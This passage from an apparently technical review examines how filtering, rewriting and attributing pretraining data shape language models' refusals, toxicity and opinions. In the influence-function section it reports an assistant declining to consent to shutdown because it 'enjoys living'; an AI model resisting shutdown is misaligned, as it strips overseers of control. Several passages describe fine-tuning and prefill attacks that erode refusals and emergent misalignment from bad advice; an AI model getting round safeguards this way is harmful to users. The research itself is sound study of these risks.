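where each *v* is a direction of length 1. In very small networks that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as it became more common. The language models gave some support to this account. Simple classifiers reading the activations identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none.

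If the same holds for other concepts, a model that has seen few examples of a kind of misconduct may represent it too indistinctly for post-training to target. However, the amount that worked here was about two billion tokens, far more than any rare content would provide. The models given 4chan text were also trained on more text overall.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering out harmful text with rewriting it, using models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained one model on the raw text and another only on text rated 0. For further models, they added rewritten versions of the text the filter had removed. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the pictures show and why they are painful.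 They also used the most harmful pages to generate dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

All the models complied with almost no harmful requests immediately after safety training. The researchers therefore fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which can erode refusals, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
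|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8 |
| Text rated 0 and rewritten text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |

Unlike the experiment by Sam and colleagues, this one included an unfiltered model, and the filtered model did 5 points worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. The difference could also be due to chance, since Chang and colleagues found that refusal varies considerably between pretraining runs. The later gains are larger, but they come from adding text written to teach safe conduct, and pruning only removes text.

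The results also show that post-training can set a model's default behavior almost regardless of the pretraining corpus. The effects of differences in pretraining appeared only after further training had weakened that default, so a study of pruning that tested only plain requests would have missed them.

### Why filtering removes knowledge more reliably than conduct

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology that could be relevant to weapons. Its stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final stage. The filtered models scored at chance on questions that required them to rate each answer separately, and their general abilities did not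 decline.

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within several hundred steps. But when a passage in the prompt contained the answer, the filtered models readily used it. They lacked the knowledge, but filtering had not made them more likely to refuse to provide it.

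O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis to reconcile this with the results on toxicity. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a model can't easily reconstruct it once those documents are removed. Toxicity and attempts to comply with harmful requests don't need precise knowledge. A model can insult someone with words it learned from ordinary text, and it can try to help with a crime without knowing how to commit it. Removing bad examples therefore leaves the model able to misbehave, but takes away material that could teach it to recognise misbehaviour.

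Even knowledge can survive a filter that removes too little. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters on text about invented drugs and their effects. They treated a text as harmful if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it. When they removed those texts but kept descriptions of each drug's effects, the models could still work backwards from a dangerous effect to a drug. The models gave harmful answers to 31% of requests when the attacker supplied the first word of the answer, and to 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both figures close to zero, but also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

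### What pruning could do to recognition

Pruning can affect refusals even if it removes only knowledge, because recognising harm depends partly on knowledge. In an invented example, a fraud against elderly migrants has a harmless-sounding name, and only 30 forum posts by victims, many in nonstandard English, describe how it works. A difficulty pruner that keeps text of middling perplexity might drop nearly all of them. The finished assistant would still refuse to help with fraud in general, but if someone asked for a telephone script for this scheme by name, it might not recognise that the script was for a fraud.

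Standard safety tests would probably miss the problem because they mainly cover well-known harms. If the pruner also removed a lot of abusive forum text, the model's output might even look cleaner. Deduplication is less of a threat, although semantic deduplication might merge accounts that describe different versions of the scheme.

This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments specifically removed rare examples. A direct test would be to prune a corpus by perplexity, train models on it, and then ask them to identify obscure harms and to respond to requests involving those harms.

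### Larger models and heavier post-training

The main objection to these findings is that the models in the experiments on toxicity and refusals had at most 1.7 billion parameters and received little post-training. A larger model might learn to recognise harm from safety training alone, even if its pretraining data contained few bad examples.

Li, Tang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They divided pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each one. They compared these models with others that saw such verdicts only in post-training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with verdicts in pretraining caught 91% of unsafe responses. The others caught 80% but raised fewer false alarms. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those that saw verdicts only in post-training rapidly improved with size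 at recognizing unsafe responses, and the gap narrowed but had not closed at 4 billion.

Recognition learned in both stages also held up better when an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, as long as the developer kept control of the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the developer's protections, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 79.5%, so early training did not make the behaviour permanent. This experiment added judgments to pretraining rather than removing bad examples, so it tests the objection only indirectly.

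Heavier post-training could narrow the gap further, since reinforcement learning helped in OpenAI's experiment whichever documents the model was trained on. But not every released assistant receives thorough safety training, as Mistral-7B-Instruct's high rate of compliance suggests. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap at 4 billion parameters to the much wider range of situations in pretraining text. If that is right, larger models will close the gap first on common harms that post-training examples cover, and last on obscure ones that appear only rarely in the pretraining text.

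## Minority points of view: default opinions and the ability to voice others

Pruning could make a model less likely to bring up a minority point of view by default, or worse at explaining it when asked. Suppose a user asks whether witnesses in court should swear an oath. Many Quakers refuse to, partly because promising the truth on one occasion implies a lower standard on others. A model might never mention this objection unprompted but still explain it well on request, or it might mention that Quakers object but be unable to say why.

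Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call these losses default collapse and steerability loss, and point out that either can occur without the other. Results from released models support this. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that, by default, Gemma 3 27B endorsed limitations on human rights less than every other model tested except one, but its answers shifted the most when the prompt told it to favour individual rights or government authority.

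### Which quantity each loss should follow

When a question leaves the position open, a model that predicts text well should by default express each position roughly in proportion to its share of the texts on that topic.

When a question names a minority position, texts on the other side matter much less than they do for the model's default opinions. To voice the position, the model needs to have learned its arguments, vocabulary and replies to objections, and any one text may contain only some of these. The ability to voice a view should therefore depend mainly on how many times the model saw texts expressing it during training.

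Both predictions are inferences, and nobody seems to have tested them on opinions. Suppose a corpus contains 200 texts for a minority view and 1,800 against it. Cutting these to 50 and 450 should leave the model's default opinion unchanged but make the model worse at explaining the minority view. Keeping the 200 and adding 6,000 opposing texts should make the model express the view less often by default, since the view's share falls from 10% to 2.5%, but the model should still explain it about as well. The experimenter would adjust the amount of unrelated text to keep every training run the same length. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) partly measures the ability to voice a view, using multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can answer as a member of either community in 30 contrasting pairs from Reddit. Choosing an answer is easier than explaining a view, so the experiment would also need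 to have the model write arguments.

Research on facts offers some indirect evidence about how exposure affects a model's ability to voice a minority view. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on text about where 2,000 invented people live. The model named the right city for 99% of people who appeared hundreds of times, 65% of those who appeared a few times, and 31% of those who appeared about once. But Le chose training settings that would produce a wide spread in accuracy, and within one corpus the exposure count and the corpus share rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Wei and colleagues found that adding unrelated text weakens memory even when the count stays the same, so the ability to voice a view may depend partly on corpus share too.

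Models seem able to argue both sides of some disputes. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) covers questions without a consensus answer, and its judge models gave similar scores to the arguments for each side. But the judges gave high scores to almost everything, and well-known disputes usually have plenty of text on both sides.

### Political balance in training corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the balance between two large camps, the political left and right. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

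| Dataset | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile, deduplicated | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

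The true ratios may be higher, because the method found only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles labelled by people, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared the datasets with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored a dataset as

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*),

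where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. This is the share within the topic on a different scale. In the Pile sample, for instance, 2,697 documents supported civil rights and minority protections and 887 opposed them, so supporters had a 75% share and the score was 0.51. To score the models, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, in many wordings.

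Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset it had trained on, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88. It ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. High correlations are expected if defaults follow the share within the topic, but they are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each correlation uses only eight issues. The four pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a corpus it had not trained on almost as well as its own. Correlation also measures only whether the scores vary similarly across issues, so a model's opinions could be much more one-sided than its corpus and the correlation could still be near 1.

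The corpora leaned in the same direction on every issue, even though their developers used different sources and filters. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, differed significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora only on foreign policy and free-market economics, and there only in how strongly they leaned. This similarity matters for pruning because it suggests that curation only modestly changes the balance between the main political camps.

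The two Olmo 3 corpora differ in how much political text they contain, but little in its balance. In Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered corpus, 4.9% of documents lean left or right, compared with 6.0% in Dolma 3. Dolmino 3 has about 15% fewer right-leaning documents per million, but they make up 38% of its political text, compared with 36% in Dolma 3. If the inference about the two losses is right, filtering like this would hardly change a model's default opinions but could make it slightly worse at voicing either side.

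However, this comparison isn't a pruning experiment, because Dolmino 3 is not simply a filtered subset of Dolma 3. Text that looks like conversations with an assistant is among the common political topics in Dolmino 3 but not among the main topics in Dolma 3. The same model trained on both corpora, so we can't separate their effects on its opinions. In the corresponding pair for Olmo 2, the filtered corpus had a higher share of political text (7.0% against 5.8%).

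The balance between left and right is also weak evidence about small groups. Both sides have a huge number of documents in many styles, so a pruner would need a strong bias to change their ratio noticeably. A pruner could, for example, remove every Quaker essay on oaths without affecting these figures.

### Changing the balance deliberately

Two experiments measured the effect of changing the political text a model trained on. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia and another on Grokipedia's versions of the same articles, with about 165 million tokens and identical settings. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, and earlier work had found that its political content leans further right than Wikipedia's.

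Each copy then held five-turn debates with simulated users of different politics. Every type of user argued both for and against each proposition, so a user's politics did not determine the position they defended. The table shows how much more often the model accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, in percentage points after statistical adjustment.

| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
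|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

The choice of encyclopedia shifted the smaller model by 14.4 points, calculated before rounding, and the larger one by 8.5. Since the two versions of each model differed only in their fine-tuning text, this is good evidence that the text's slant can change behaviour. It is less clear how much of the shift comes from the balance of positions, because the encyclopedias also differ in their sources and wording. The experiment measured a model's receptiveness to other people's arguments, which is related to its default opinions but not the same. It also replaced text late in training, when text has the most influence, whereas pruning removes text from the whole of pretraining. All runs used a single random seed.

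*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text making up a small share of a corpus can make up a much larger share of the documents on a particular topic. The researchers looked for text scripted or selected by the Chinese state in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl. They found matches in 1.64% of all the Chinese documents, but in between 3.28% and 23.98% of those that mention particular political leaders and institutions.

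The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The effect of the scripted articles survived some post-training, though the articles were concentrated late in pretraining.

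Deduplication could reduce this kind of influence. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so much of the text had spread by copying. Exact-substring matching would probably remove many of the shared passages. The benefit could be greatest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. But removing copies can't add dissenting texts that censors have kept off the web.

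### How post-training can cause either loss

After fine-tuning, a model may fail to voice a view even if its pretraining corpus contained plenty of text about it. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of three existing models towards opposite sides of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. Each copy soon defaulted to its trained side on almost every new question, and with more training it stopped choosing the other side even when told to. The ability to give the other side on request lasted longer in written answers than in multiple-choice ones, and some versions could still argue for a view in their own words when they no longer picked the matching option.

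Nobody had removed any pretraining text, so low exposure can't explain this loss. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view. The researchers briefly trained Llama 3.1 to match answers to views, without asking it to adopt either one. The rate at which it followed instructions to take a side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default opinion barely changed.

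This suggests a way to find out why an assistant can't voice a view. If post-training has only made the knowledge hard to use, a little training of this kind should make it usable again. If pruning removed the arguments from the corpus, matching exercises that don't contain those arguments shouldn't help the model explain them.

Post-training can also make differences in default opinions hard to see. Preference training and reinforcement learning often maximize a reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If answers on the majority side all earn *Δ* more reward than those on the minority side, the odds of a majority-side answer grow by a factor of exp(*βΔ*).

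Suppose three models start with the minority shares from the earlier worked example as their defaults (10% without pruning, 20% after deduplication and 3.7% after difficulty pruning). If *βΔ* is 2, they would give the minority view about 1.5%, 3.3% and 0.5% of the time after training. The ratios between the models' odds would be unchanged, but users would rarely see the minority view from any of them.

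Developers can also set a model's default opinions directly. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty when the mix of views in a model's answers departs from a chosen target. In a preliminary test, the penalty moved the mix closer to the target. It could make a view more common in the model's answers, but it couldn't supply arguments the model never learned.

### Rare words over generations of models

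Research on model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models, shows more clearly how selecting likely text affects rare content. Le trained ten generations of OPT-125m, a small pretrained model. Each generation was the original model fine-tuned on 4,000 short passages, most or all of them written by the previous generation. The table shows the number of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) in the training text after ten generations, as a percentage of the number at the start.

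| Training text in each generation | Rare words remaining (%) |
|---|---|
| Model output only | 59 |
| Model output, random half kept | 57 |
| Model output, likeliest half kept | 5 |
| 70% model output, 30% human text | 81 |

The filtered runs generated twice as much text and discarded half, so all four runs trained on the same amount. Discarding a random half made almost no difference, but keeping the half to which the model assigned the highest probability removed nearly every rare word.

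Keeping the most likely passages means keeping the text with the lowest perplexity, so a pruner that does this to a web corpus should also remove rare content faster than random selection would. A pruner that keeps the middle of the range would still lose the least likely text. Le tested the opposite rule, selecting passages with rare words, on a much simpler model based on three-word sequences. With text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, this kept 56% of the rare words after twelve generations, compared with 20% without a filter, but the model became worse at predicting human text because the filter also kept more errors.

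The analogy with pruning is limited, mainly because a pruner usually filters a corpus once, while Le filtered the output of each new model. If the loss had been spread evenly over the ten generations, keeping the most likely half of the output would have removed about 26% of the remaining rare words each time, compared with about 5% for a random half. That difference is still substantial, but far smaller than the difference after ten generations. A pretraining corpus also contains a great deal of human text, and even 10% human text was enough to stop the decline in Le's experiments.

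The effect also depends on which model scores the text. Keeping the most likely passages was no worse than keeping a random half when the three-word model scored its own output, but only 2% of the rare words remained when a separate model trained on human text did the scoring. Perplexity pruning often uses a separate scoring model too, although the text being scored is mostly written by humans.

Rare words are also an imperfect proxy for rare opinions. The Quaker objection to oaths needs no unusual vocabulary, so a clearly written essay about it might have ordinary perplexity and survive pruning. A view expressed mostly in dialect or specialist language would be more likely to be removed. This risk could grow if model output makes up more of the web, because new crawls would include more text written by models that were themselves trained on filtered data.

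## Tracing dispositions to training documents

The experiments described so far removed or added text and then looked for a change in behaviour. Training data attribution instead starts with something a trained model does and estimates how much each training document contributed to it.

For pruning, the most useful thing to learn is how many documents a disposition depends on. If a pruner keeps one document in ten at random, a disposition that depends on five documents has a 59% chance of losing all five. If it depends on 500,000, about 50,000 will remain, and the model will probably still learn it. But depending on many documents only protects a disposition against random loss. If most of the 500,000 share a trait that the pruner selects against, such as high perplexity, nearly all of them could be removed.

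### The question and the formula

Zhang and colleagues needed 400 models to measure counterfactual memorization. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, require only one trained model. They estimate a similar effect, namely how the model would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

Let *θ* be the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, *θ*) its loss on document *z*. Ordinary training looks for the *θ* that minimizes the average loss over all *N* documents. Now give *z* a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes

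(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*).

Let *f*(*θ*) be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model gives a certain answer to a certain question. The influence of *z* is the rate at which *f* changes as *ε* rises from zero:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The last term is the gradient of the document's loss. Its negative is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. *H* is the curvature of the average loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would greatly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus and enlarges those that would barely change it. The first term, the gradient of the behaviour *f*, then gives the effect of the movement on *f*. Deleting a document lowers its weight by 1/*N*, so *f* should change by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

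In a simple example, a model has one parameter, *θ*, which estimates how often texts on some question take the minority side. Of 1,000 texts, 100 take the minority side (scored as 1) and 900 the majority side (scored as 0). If the loss on a text with score *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)², the best estimate is the average, 0.1. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for a minority text is −0.9, so the text's influence on *θ* is 0.9. The formula predicts that deleting one minority text lowers the estimate by 0.0009, and the true figure is 0.000901. But the formula calculates the effect of each deletion as if no other text had been deleted, so its predictions for deleting all 100 add up to a fall of 0.09. That leaves an estimate of 0.01, when the true answer is zero.

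The formula also gives an estimate for pruning followed by rereading. Let *S* be the total influence of the documents that support a behaviour. At the minimum the influences of all documents add up to zero, so the opposing documents have a total of −*S*. If the pruner keeps a fraction *k* of the corpus, *s* of the supporting influence and *s*₀ of the opposing influence, and each remaining document counts 1/*k* times as much, the estimated change in *f* is

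(*s* − *s*₀)*S*/(*kN*).

In the example, *S* is 90. A pruner that keeps 25 minority and 475 majority texts should lower the estimate by 0.05, which is correct, since 25 is 5% of 500. The estimate, like the share within the topic, changes only when the pruner removes the two sides at different rates. A disposition with broad support is therefore at risk mainly from a pruner that does this.

### Why the estimate is poor for deep networks

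Unlike the one-parameter model, which has a single best solution that training reaches, a large neural network has many good solutions, and developers stop training it before the loss stops falling. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the curvature matrix may then have no usable inverse, which would leave the classical formula undefined. In practice, researchers replace the matrix with a related one that can be inverted and add a damping term.

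Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this makes the estimate differ from the effect of actually deleting data. They trained five classifiers on images of handwritten digits, deleted one training image at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the change after retraining from scratch. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, so the estimates predicted the effect of deletion poorly.

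Most of the gap came from three sources. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution, whereas the formula describes a small step from the existing one. Damping keeps that step short. If the original training stopped early, much of the change from further training without an image is due to the extra training. Errors in the arithmetic and from treating the effect as linear were much smaller.

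Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate the effect of pushing a trained model away from one example while keeping its parameters, and its predictions on the training data, close to what they were. For this quantity, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. That is accurate enough to find mislabelled examples, but pruning is a different case because the model never sees the removed documents. The error from the linear approximation also rose sharply with the number of examples removed, and pruning often removes more than half of a corpus. Influence scores can therefore suggest which documents to test, but measuring the effect of removing them requires retraining.

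### The texts behind an answer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one conversation they traced, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines, saying it enjoys living and learning.

For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. A separate search, limited to texts that shared distinctive words with the conversation, ranked a monologue about chronic illness first. In all three, someone faces an end and struggles to go on, though none is a near copy of the answer. For a model with 810 million parameters,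 the top texts included a history of Anglican bishops in America and an article on Israeli coalition politics. They shared little with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing".

The documents that support a disposition may therefore not mention its subject. A blocklist of AI terms could remove the scene with Hal but would keep the passage about the man in the desert. This might be one reason the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* still made some misaligned choices. For the same reason, small models may give a misleading picture of which documents matter to large ones.

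Grosse and colleagues found that a text's influence on a model also depends on the order of its information. They wrote texts about the first president of an invented republic and estimated how much each one influenced a model's ability to complete a sentence with his name. Texts that described the office and then gave the name had high influence. When the name came first, the description of the office added no influence. Similarly, a page might teach a model how to act only if it describes the occasion before the right conduct. A search for a norm could therefore overcount the documents that support it. Order may matter less now, since the recent models that Calderon and colleagues tested could answer reversed questions about many facts.

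These results are also limited because the researchers searched only part of the corpus and traced the answers through pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave them. The scores therefore show which of the searched texts made an answer available before post-training, but they don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

### How spread out the support is

Many training texts contributed to each answer that Grosse and colleagues traced, though some contributed much more than others. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer, but they scanned millions of texts, so that 1% was still tens of thousands. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a text multiplied the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. No text reached that level for any of the eight answers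 they plotted, and few exceeded 0.1. A particular answer of several sentences is so improbable without training that many texts must have contributed. Random pruning would be unlikely to erase a disposition supported by so many texts.

A deletion experiment on toxic language had a similar result. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They scored each document by its average influence on a large set of toxic completions, so that the score reflected a general tendency rather than one answer. Then they deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. They trained every model for four passes through its data, so the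 model with half the documents also trained for half as long, which may partly explain its worse perplexity and accuracy.

Documents throughout the corpus may contribute to toxicity, or the ranking may have been bad. Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained many common words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity. The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested suggest that both explanations are partly right. Their strictest filter on the Pile lowered toxic output by about as much as deleting half the documents did here, so two very different rankings reached a similar limit. But their moderate filter achieved most of that reduction while removing far less text, which suggests that influence scores missed some of the documents that mattered most. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ.

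Coalson and colleagues instead score individual tokens, subtracting each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones. They favour documents with many high-scoring tokens and select about 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones. They then train the model to give the selected tokens a low probability, which lowered toxicity by up to a factor of ten. This is a much stronger intervention than deleting the tokens. They chose it because a model can still learn toxicity from whatever a deletion leaves behind.

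The result suggests that whole documents are too coarse a unit for tracing dispositions, but it doesn't show that toxicity comes from 2% of the text. A page may contribute to a disposition through one sentence, and pruning by the page's average perplexity or its duplicates will keep or remove that sentence for reasons unrelated to the disposition.

Fine-tuning experiments can measure redundancy more directly, because retraining takes little compute. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers to 45% of the test prompts, which covered subjects from household accidents to ruling the world.

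The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 random seeds for each condition. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference, because many examples taught the same disposition. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on just 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to match the full dataset.

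Pruning would have this effect only if the pruner's scores tracked each example's influence. Paulo and colleagues found that an example's loss, and therefore its perplexity, predicted little about its influence, so pruning this dataset by perplexity would probably have been much like removing examples at random. Ratings of how harmful each example was predicted influence somewhat better, and the more influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more confident. These results may not carry over to a web corpus, because all 5,900 examples were bad advice on one subject, while perplexity in a web corpus also separates dialects, formats and topics.

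A model's tendency to refuse requests on one subject may depend partly on training examples about unrelated subjects. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, examined 200 fine-tuning pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They built a simple formula that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from 75 features of its internal activity. Then they simulated one training step on each pair and recalculated the formula. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and questions about copyright.

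When people reviewed the pairs that the method had flagged, removed the misdirected ones and retrained the model, its accuracy at refusing only harmful requests rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, a difference of nine prompts out of 200. The model had scored 85.0% before this fine-tuning. The researchers ran one seed and did not test random removal, and their formula predicted refusals correctly only 64% to 70% of the time. The case is more useful as an illustration that losing examples on one subject could change refusals on another.

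### How far to trust the scores

When no document has a high score, the support may be spread across many documents, or the method may have failed to find it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that methods are likely to fail when support is broad. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. For each fact taught by *N* documents, they measured the proportion of those documents that were among the *N* with the highest scores. As *N* rose from 1 to 50, this proportion fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for a method called TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used.

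Part of the reason lies in the gradient of the document's loss. For a token to which the model gives probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss is

(1 − *p*) × the gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the crucial token with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the other one. The token that states the fact then contributes almost nothing to the score, while dozens of uninformative tokens contribute noise. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the proportion found from 0.01 to 1.00.

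The older methods might find no source for a norm that many pages state. A norm with only one or two sources is easier to trace, which is useful because pruning can erase such norms most easily. However, dispositions may lack the recognisable key tokens that facts have.

Attribution methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate embedding model or shared words. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, with 50% accuracy expected by chance. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based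 on embeddings. A claim that certain documents caused a disposition may therefore depend on the choice of method.

Which examples matter most may also depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues ranked the same examples with different models, the rankings correlated at about 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice on cars, and sometimes negatively for bad advice on careers and education. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples was generally less effective when the scores came from another model. By contrast, Coalson and colleagues selected tokens with a 160-million-parameter model, and the selection also worked for models several times larger. Toxic words may be easy for any model to pick out, whereas the bad-advice examples were all harmful and differed in subtler ways.

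In *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The methods became much worse at finding the unsafe examples when the harmless ones included refusals of similar requests. A developer who deleted the documents with the highest attribution scores for harmful behaviour might therefore also delete examples of refusals. No method did best on every task, and an ordinary classifier sometimes did as well or better.

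The computation that tracing requires is becoming less of an obstacle. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model and stored the results so that new queries don't repeat most of the work. *Olmo 3* drew on about 800 times as many web documents. A small scoring model could make scoring that many more practical. Coalson and colleagues needed 7.5 hours on one processor to score a billion tokens with theirs. At that rate, the 5.9 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would take about 44,000 processor-hours.

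### Past contribution and the effect of a change

Even with a perfect record of what each document contributed, a developer would not know what to prune. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole mixture. Each change affects behaviour differently, and an estimate of one effect is not evidence about another. Pruning a corpus and training on the rest more than once is closest to replacing the mixture, because it changes the weight of every document at once.

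A document's value also depends on what the model already knows and how much training remains. Text may add little once the model has learned the disposition it helped form, or may become useful only later in training. Matlin and colleagues therefore propose using attribution to form a hypothesis about what kind of text matters, then testing it by changing the data in a short training run before starting a larger one. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and they accept that the approach fails if it cannot beat methods that need less compute, such as perplexity pruning, when total compute is equal.

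Influence scores could mislead a developer about the code of conduct with 2,000 copies. A model trained on all the copies predicts the text confidently, so each copy has a gradient near zero and therefore an influence score near zero. A developer who removed all 2,000 because of these scores would remove the code of conduct from the corpus entirely. If deduplication left one copy, the developer would have to recalculate its score on a model trained without the others, and it could then be among the highest in the corpus.
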